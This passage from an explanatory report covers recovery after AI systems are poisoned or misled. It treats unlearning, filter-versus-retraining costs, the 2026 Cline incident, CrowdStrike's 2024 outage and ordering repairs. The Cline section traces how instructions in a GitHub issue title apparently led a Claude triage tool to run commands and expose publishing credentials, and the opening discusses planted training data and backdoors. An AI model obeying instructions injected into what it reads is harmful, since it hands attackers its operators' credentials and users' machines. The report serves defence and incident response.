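Removing only the influence of the bad examples would be much faster, but this is difficult because each training step starts from the result of the one before. For instance, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the value of each training example. If the examples are 10, 50 and 10, and an attacker planted the 50, the weight goes from 0 to 5, then to 27.5, then to 18.75. Without the 50, it would have ended at 7.5.

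The planted example raised the weight by 22.5. Subtracting 22.5 from the final weight gives −3.75, which is also wrong, because training on the last example had already reversed part of that increase. The right correction is 11.25, which is easy to work out for one weight. In a large model, billions of weights affect each other's updates, so removing the effect of the bad data exactly generally requires repeating the training from the point where that data first came in.

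Saved copies of the model can shorten retraining. If an operator saved a copy each day of a 30-day training run and first used the bad data on day 25, it can repeat only the last six days. But developers often shuffle their training data, so they may have used some of the bad examples on the first day, in which case no saved copy is clean.

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen examples without repeating the training. The Neo experiments offer a little indirect evidence of how much this changes a model. Attackers used unlearning to turn stolen model versions into their own versions, hoping to make altered images that the filter would miss. This reduced the number of leaks Neo could withstand by up to 1.7, but did not defeat the system. The attackers' aim was quite different from removing poison, so the result is only a weak guide to whether an operator could use unlearning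 for that purpose.

An operator who tries unlearning also has to show that it worked. The model may stop repeating the planted statement in one wording but still produce it in another, and a backdoor may stay hidden until its trigger pattern appears in an input. Rolling back to a version that predates the contamination avoids both problems. If no such version exists, retraining on checked data is safer than unlearning.

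### Comparing the cost of a filter and of retraining

When the weights are sound, the operator can choose. In an invented example, an operator can install a filter in one hour, during which the service is offline. The filter then blocks 2 per cent of legitimate use for as long as it stays in place. Alternatively, the operator can keep the service offline for 72 hours and retrain the model, which afterwards needs no filter. One service-hour is the amount of legitimate use that the system handles in a normal hour. After t hours of operation, the filter has cost

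1 + 0.02 × t

service-hours. After a week, or 168 hours, this comes to 4.36, against 72 for retraining. The two costs are equal when t is 3,550 hours, or about 148 days, and after that the filter is the more expensive choice.

The operator can combine these options by installing the filter now, keeping the service running and training the new model on other machines. If the final swap takes the service offline for one more hour and the operator then removes the filter, the total is 1 + 0.02 × 72 + 1, or 3.44 service-hours.

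| Service-hours lost after | Filter only | Retraining offline | Filter first, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 4.36 | 72 | 3.44 |
| 148 days | About 72 | 72 | 3.44 |
| One year | About 176 | 72 | 3.44 |

Operators often combine a filter with retraining, and for good reason. Even if retraining took six weeks instead of three days, they would lose only about 22 service-hours. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-4o, but it used a system prompt instead of a filter and rolled the model back instead of retraining it.

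The result depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the filter blocked 10 per cent of legitimate use, after about 30 days it would have caused more lost use than offline retraining. At 0.05 per cent, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for Anthropic's 2026 system, this would take about 16 years. An operator with such an accurate filter has little reason to retrain just to avoid blocking legitimate requests.

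Retraining may also lastingly reduce the model's accuracy. If the new model resists the attack but gives wrong answers to an extra 1 per cent of legitimate requests, the operator loses half the benefit of removing the filter. If the extra errors exceed 2 per cent, using the filter without retraining is better in the long run. If the new model still needs a filter, as Neo's does, the false positives continue.

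The calculations so far count only lost service, not the harm from attacks that get through. Suppose that attackers make 200 attempts a day and the filter misses 5 per cent of them. During three days of retraining behind the filter, 30 attacks succeed. Keeping the service offline would prevent all 30 but lose about 69 more service-hours, so it is worth doing if one successful attack does more harm than about 2.3 hours without the service. A wrong address from a shop's chatbot probably doesn't do that much harm, but an attack on an agent that can send money or delete files easily could. The agent's operator might get most of the same protection by disabling those actions until the new model is ready.

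## When the damage spreads to other systems, with Cline in 2026 as the main case

Switching off a misled AI agent or deleting the message that misled it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. A stolen password works until somebody revokes it, and tampered software stays on every computer that installed it. Harm that spreads this way from the attacked system to other systems, accounts or people is called a cascading effect. In February 2026, the makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, removed a vulnerable AI tool within half an hour of its vulnerability becoming public. Eight days later, an unknown person used one of Cline's publishing credentials to release a tampered version of Cline, which had about 4,000 downloads before its makers withdrew it.

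### A triage tool that anyone could instruct

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 they added a tool that used Claude to read each new issue and give a first response. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) explains that the tool could also run commands on the machine that hosted it. Each issue's title went straight into Claude's input, which left the tool open to prompt injection.

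The tool could read the code and write in issues, but it couldn't change the code or publish anything. But it shared temporary storage with the process that released a new test version of Cline every night, and that process held the publishing credentials. An attacker who got the tool to run commands could leave altered files in the shared storage, wait for the nightly process to load them and then copy its credentials.

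The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) lists the dates when he tried to reach Cline and when Cline later replied. Times on 17 February are in Pacific time.

| Date | Days since the report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | −11 | Cline adds the triage tool |
| 1 January 2026 | 0 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub and by email |
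| 8 January to 7 February | 7–37 | Khan tries three more times and receives only a ticket number |
| 28 January | 27 | An unknown account opens an issue containing instructions for the tool |
| 31 January to 3 February | 30–33 | Nightly release runs fail in a suspicious way |
| 9 February | 39 | Khan publishes; Cline removes the tool within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
| 11 February | 41 | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every old credential |
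| 17 February, 03:26 | 47 | Somebody publishes the tampered version, 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, 11:23 | 47 | Cline releases a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 11:30 | 47 | Cline marks version 2.3.0 as deprecated; it revokes the exposed credential the same day |

Cline removed the tool quickly once it acted, but it did not act until 39 days after the first report. It later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable. If Cline had removed the tool in the first three weeks of January, the attempt on 28 January would have had no target.

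The issue appeared 12 days before Khan published his article, so the article didn't tip off the attacker. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. Its wording closely resembled tests that Khan had run on his own copy of Cline's code, which was publicly visible at the time. Bargury concludes that the attacker had probably been watching Khan's activity. This is plausible, and it would mean Cline had less time than a private report normally allows.

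### Which links the evidence supports

| Link in the attack | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's issue could make the tool run commands | Khan's tests on his copy; Cline accepts the finding | Proven |
| Somebody tried this on Cline's real repository | The archived issue of 28 January | Proven |
| The tool obeyed, and the nightly process loaded altered files | Failed runs with a pattern typical of this technique | Likely |
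| The attacker obtained the npm credential in this way | The timing, and an anonymous claim on 10 February to hold working credentials | Likely |
| That credential published version 2.3.0 | Cline's account, and the registry's record of an unusual publisher | Well supported |
| One person carried out every step | Inference from the other links | Unproven |

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attacker took exactly the route Khan described, but the first-hand accounts are less definite. Rizwan describes the route as one an attacker could take, and says only that an unauthorised party used a compromised credential. Khan calls the triage tool the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* likewise says that the actor "reportedly" exploited the tool.

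None of these accounts includes a log of the tool's run on 28 January, which could show whether Claude followed the instructions. Claude followed them in all of Khan's tests, so the route is the best available explanation.

The attacker's motive is also uncertain. The same account had tried a different technique on a test repository that New Relic, a software company, had set up for people to find flaws in. Because of this and the mild contents of the tampered release, Bargury suspects the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration. Cline had to make the same repairs either way, because it couldn't know what the holder of a stolen credential would do next.

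### What still needed repair after the tool was gone

Removing the triage tool closed the input channel. This required no change to Claude's weights, and Cline never put the tool back into service. But removing the tool didn't revoke a credential that somebody had already copied, so that had to be done separately.

Cline used different credentials for each place it published its software. On 9 February it replaced the ones for two stores that distribute its code editor extension. It also tried to revoke the one for npm, a public registry of software packages that developers install, but deleted the wrong credential. Staff then checked npm's management page, which showed no active credentials because it didn't list the exposed one.

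The next day, an anonymous sender told Khan that they held working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that all old credentials were invalid. Cline later admitted that it should have investigated his warning more carefully. Testing the exposed credential itself would have revealed the mistake, and Cline now requires such a test.

The second repair was to the package. Version 2.3.0 contained the same program as the previous version, plus one line that installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security firm StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes. A user account, rather than Cline's automated pipeline, had published it, and it had no signed record of its origin.

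Cline withdrew the release about eight hours after publication. If downloads arrived at a steady rate, withdrawing it after 14 minutes would have limited downloads to about 120. Likhith doesn't say when StepSecurity alerted Cline, so it is unclear how much of the delay Cline could have avoided.

According to Cline's advisory, which appears in GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the clean version was released seven minutes before the tampered one was deprecated. Deprecating a package warns people who try to install it but doesn't remove copies already installed.

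Users therefore had to repair their own machines. Updating Cline replaced the tampered version but did not remove OpenClaw, a separate program, which users had to uninstall with a second command. The number of affected machines is probably not exactly 4,000, since one machine may download a package several times and some downloads may come from automated scanners. Nobody has published how many users finished the clean-up, or when.

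Opinions differ on how dangerous the unwanted program was. Cline says OpenClaw is legitimate and poses no security risk, and that nobody accessed any user data. The security firm Endor Labs thought affected users didn't need to change their passwords. Likhith is more worried, because OpenClaw has broad access to a machine and can keep running in the background after the user updates or removes Cline. He sells monitoring for this kind of attack, but his point about access is sound, because an agent that can read files and run commands shouldn't be on a computer without its owner's knowledge, even if its makers mean no harm.

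Finally, Cline had to find out whether the attacker had altered anything else. Staff checked every release on four distribution channels from 21 December to 17 February. They compared the npm packages published during the original exposure period, file by file, with the source code, and traced the other releases to authorised runs of the release process. They found no other unauthorised release. An earlier audit, finished by 11 February, had also found nothing, but it covered releases only up to 9 February and couldn't rule out later use of a credential that still worked.

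### The longest chain of tasks

Some repairs can run side by side, while others have to wait. If staff rebuild a computer while a stolen key still works, the attacker can get back in. The finish time of each task is

its own duration + the latest finish time among the tasks it must wait for

and full restoration comes when the last task finishes. This equals the length of the longest chain of dependent tasks, which project managers call the critical path.

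In an invented example, hidden instructions have misled a company's AI agent into giving away keys to other machines.

| Task | Has to wait for | Duration in hours | Finished at hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a filter that blocks the instructions | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Revoke the stolen keys | Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Rebuild the affected machines | Revoked keys | 72 | 76 |
| Audit the rebuilt machines and their data | Rebuilt machines | 120 | 196 |

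Full restoration takes 196 hours, or a little over eight days. The filter isn't part of the longest chain, so installing it in ten minutes instead of an hour doesn't shorten the total. Halving the time to revoke the keys saves two hours, and halving the audit saves 60.

A delay in installing the filter can still lengthen the total recovery time by adding work to the other tasks. Suppose the attack spreads to 20 more machines every hour until the filter is installed, and staff can rebuild five machines an hour. Each hour of delay then adds four hours of rebuilding. The company should install the filter quickly to limit the damage, but once the damage has stopped growing, extra effort is better spent on the audit than on the filter.

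A task that staff wrongly believe they have finished can cause a much longer delay. Suppose they miss one stolen key, and the attacker uses it at hour 76 to enter the rebuilt machines. If staff have to start again, they finish at hour 272. A half-hour test of the old keys before rebuilding would have avoided most of this delay.

Cline's mistake had a similar effect on a smaller scale. After the tampered release, staff had to revoke the right credential, publish a clean package and extend an audit they had already completed. Users had to clean affected machines. Removing the AI tool took half an hour, but eight days passed between the two attempts to revoke the credential.

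### CrowdStrike's faulty file in July 2024

The largest measured gap between withdrawing bad data and repairing the affected machines comes from an accident. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a data file for Falcon, its security program that runs deep inside Windows, and the file made Windows crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

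Falcon's AI models played no part in the failure. The file held rules for recognising suspicious behaviour, which Falcon applies separately from its models. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one new rule needed a 21st piece of information, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed. The weakness had been in the program since February, but no earlier file had triggered it. The failure resembled one caused by bad input to an AI model with sound weights, in that the program hadn't changed that day.

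Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many belonged to large organisations, and CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* cites an insurance firm's estimate that the failure would cost Fortune 500 companies more than 5 billion dollars.

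Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but didn't repair those that had. Falcon stores these files on disk, so a machine that restarted could load the bad file again. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gives separate instructions for machines that kept crashing before they could receive the corrected file.

| Stage | Time since the release of the file |
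|---|---|
| CrowdStrike withdraws the file | 1.3 hours |
| Automated repair methods become available, after manual repair | About 3 days |
| More than 97% of installed copies are online | About 140 hours |
| About 99% are online | About 260 hours |

The percentages come from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). They compare the number of Windows copies of Falcon online, whether or not they had crashed, with the number online before the update, so they don't show what share of the crashed machines had recovered. A figure of 97 per cent would mean that nine in ten crashed machines were working again if the crash took down 30 per cent of all copies, but only seven in ten if it took down 10 per cent. The number online also normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the final 99 per cent could be close to a full recovery.

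CrowdStrike took even longer to correct the weakness in the program. On 25 July it added a check against reading past the end of the data, and it planned to make the corrected versions generally available by 9 August, three weeks after the crash. It could block faulty files of this kind sooner by changing the check it runs on files before release.

### Releasing an emergency update in stages

The rules in CrowdStrike's file had the same purpose as an emergency filter. CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, first internally and then to early adopters, but it didn't do this with the rule files. For those, it relied on an automatic check, which contained an error, and on earlier files of the same type having caused no trouble.

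It has since begun releasing these files in stages as well, starting with a small "canary" group of machines. Staff wait between stages and watch for crashes, slow machines and a jump in false positives. If they see a problem, they go back to the earlier file. Customers can also choose when and where they receive updates.

If the faulty file had first gone to 1 per cent of the machines it eventually affected, and staff had stopped the release there, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staff probably would have stopped it, because the fault was so obvious.

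Staged release makes most users wait longer for protection. Suppose the wait is two hours, and an attack compromises 50 machines an hour that the new file would have protected. Even if each compromised machine does as much harm as 100 crashed ones, the delay does no more harm than 10,000 crashes. A faulty file sent to everyone would crash about 8.4 million more machines than one stopped at the first stage, so staging is worthwhile if more than about one file in 840 has such a fault. If the attack compromises 5,000 machines an hour, the break-even point is about one file in eight, and the operator has good reason to shorten the stages.

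Even shortened stages are useful, since 15 minutes on a few thousand machines would reveal a file that crashes every computer it reaches. Machines should also keep the last file that worked and return to it automatically after a failed start, because an operator can't send a correction to a machine that can't stay online.

### A simulated power grid that recovered once and collapsed once

Damage doesn't always grow in proportion to the attack. *Resilience Revisited* (Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos, April 2026) illustrates this with a computer simulation that involves no AI system, either as a target or as an attacker. The paper bases its two scenarios on a December 2025 cyberattack on Poland's power grid, but tests them on a standard model grid with ten conventional generators and nine solar plants.

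In the smaller attack, a false control command cuts one solar plant's output from 190 megawatts to zero. The other generators briefly oscillate and then settle. The performance score, which combines how close the grid's frequency is to normal with how well the generators keep in step, falls by 3.8 per cent and returns to 99.9 per cent of its earlier level within 1.45 seconds. No customers need to be disconnected.

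The wider attack disconnects six solar plants with a combined output of 1,115 megawatts. Operators lose communication with all six, and demand is 25 per cent higher to represent a cold winter day. The generators start to compensate, then fall out of step. The grid collapses 14.22 seconds into the simulation, about eight seconds after the attack starts, based on the published phase lengths.

The plants in the second attack supplied about six times as much power as the single plant in the first, and the grid couldn't recover by itself at all, rather than taking six times as long. The experiment doesn't show at what point the grid lost that ability, or which change mattered most, because the lost power, lost communications and higher demand all occurred at the same time. Testing each change separately would have been more informative.

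The researchers also measure the total loss of performance, which was 0.03 after the first attack and 1.01 after the second, about 33 times as much. This understates the difference, because the simulation covers only about 15 seconds and so apparently counts less than one second of the blackout. A real blackout could last for hours, and most of the loss would come after the measurement ends.

A second measure combines three scores between 0 and 1, for lost generation (p), disturbed operation (o) and compromised computer systems (c):

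index = (p + o + c) / 3 + γ × p × o × c

The last term represents the extra harm from damage of all three kinds at once. The researchers chose the values of γ themselves, 0 for the small attack and 1 for the wide one, which gives index values of 0.132 and 1.054. The average of the three scores alone rises more than fivefold, from 0.132 to 0.705, yet the researchers attribute the index's nearly eightfold increase solely to interaction between the three kinds of damage. The collapse is therefore better evidence of a cascading effect than the index is.

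An operator whose AI system sends commands to physical equipment should limit how much of that equipment one faulty system can affect. The simulated grid could absorb the loss of one plant without any repair to the attacked controls. After the collapse, restoring the grid would have required more work than repairing those controls.

### Limiting how far the damage can spread

The most direct measure is to give an AI tool narrow permissions. Khan recommended that a tool like Cline's only be able to read files and use the few GitHub functions it needs, not run commands or edit anything. Rizwan says that any future automation at Cline will follow this principle. The principle also fits David C's rule on privileges for models that read outsiders' text.

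Cline's tool looked fairly restricted because it had no permission to change code or publish releases, but the storage it shared with the release process made it dangerous. Operators therefore have to check what other systems will later read or run because of a tool, as well as the tool's own permissions. Cline no longer uses shared storage in any process that handles publishing credentials.

Credentials can also be too broad. The ones in the nightly process were meant for test versions, but they could also publish the version that ordinary users install. Khan suggested separate accounts and package names for test releases, so that a stolen test credential would give access only to test users. Cline's plugin for JetBrains code editors had its own repository and credentials, which the flaw never exposed.

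Short-lived credentials make it less important to find and revoke every stolen one. Cline's npm credential still worked on 17 February, eight days after the tool was removed. If each credential had expired after one hour, any stolen by 9 February would have been useless long before then. Cline now publishes to npm only through a system that identifies each automated run and gives it no long-lived credential. This wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the release process while it is running, but the attacker would have to act at once instead of keeping the credential for later.

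Actions that staff can easily reverse also limit the damage, but publishing software is hard to reverse. Cline could withdraw a package from npm but not from its users' machines. Waiting before installing a new package helps because installation is hard to undo. Likhith describes a check, sold by his company, that by default rejects packages less than two days old. That rule would have blocked version 2.3.0, which Cline withdrew after eight hours. The rule works because automated scanners examine new packages even if no one has installed them. It also delays urgent security fixes, so an organisation needs a way to approve those individually.

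The same idea applies to an AI agent's other actions. The agent can save an email as a draft, move a file to a recoverable folder or schedule a payment for the next day. Staff who detect an attack in time can cancel these actions, which is much quicker than asking a bank or a stranger to return what the agent sent. The delay matters little to users for most tasks, but it makes the agent useless for some, such as paying a bill due in an hour.

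### A minimum service during repair

When the longest chain of repairs takes days, an operator needs a way to keep working in the meantime. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (Chiu, 2026) studies this problem in factories hit by ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. These attacks don't target AI systems, but the order of repairs raises similar difficulties.

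Chiu points out that a factory can rebuild its servers and still be unable to produce anything. Workers may not be able to log in, quality records may be unreliable, or nobody may know whether it is safe to reconnect the machinery. He therefore proposes that factories first restore the smallest production capability that is safe, trustworthy and useful. For each part, staff need evidence that the backup is clean, the accounts are sound and the necessary suppliers can deliver. The proposal is a way of setting priorities, based on a review of research, official guidance and public incidents. Chiu doesn't claim to have tested it in a working factory.

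The invented company with the 196-hour restoration would begin with the few machines that do the most important work. Suppose a tenth of the machines can provide 40 per cent of normal service. If the work divides evenly, staff revoke the keys in 4 hours, rebuild these machines in 7.2 and audit them in 12, so the minimum service starts after 23.2 hours. While one team audits these machines, another rebuilds the rest. Full service returns after 184 hours, because a tenth of the audit is already complete when the last machine is ready.

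Without a minimum service, the company loses 196 hours of normal service. With one, it loses all service for 23.2 hours and 60 per cent of service for the next 160.8 hours, a total equivalent to about 120 hours of normal service. The longest chain is only 12 hours shorter, but the company avoids nearly two fifths of the loss.

An operator has to decide in advance which functions belong to this minimum, because those functions must work without the parts under repair. A customer service agent might answer general questions from a fixed set of approved documents, while people handle refunds and account changes. If the agent still needs the compromised mailbox or the stolen keys to answer those questions, it isn't ready to resume.

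Chiu also lists badly managed partial operation as one way recovery fails. Staff working by hand may skip checks the software used to make, and their records may not match the restored database. The parcel depot's workers, for example, would need to note where they sent each parcel so the sorter didn't later count it as missing.

Cline could easily provide the minimum service, because people could read new issues themselves and the editor extensions remained safe to use while the company repaired the npm package. An organisation that has handed a whole task to an AI system and no longer has staff who know how to do it would have to rebuild that ability during the incident.
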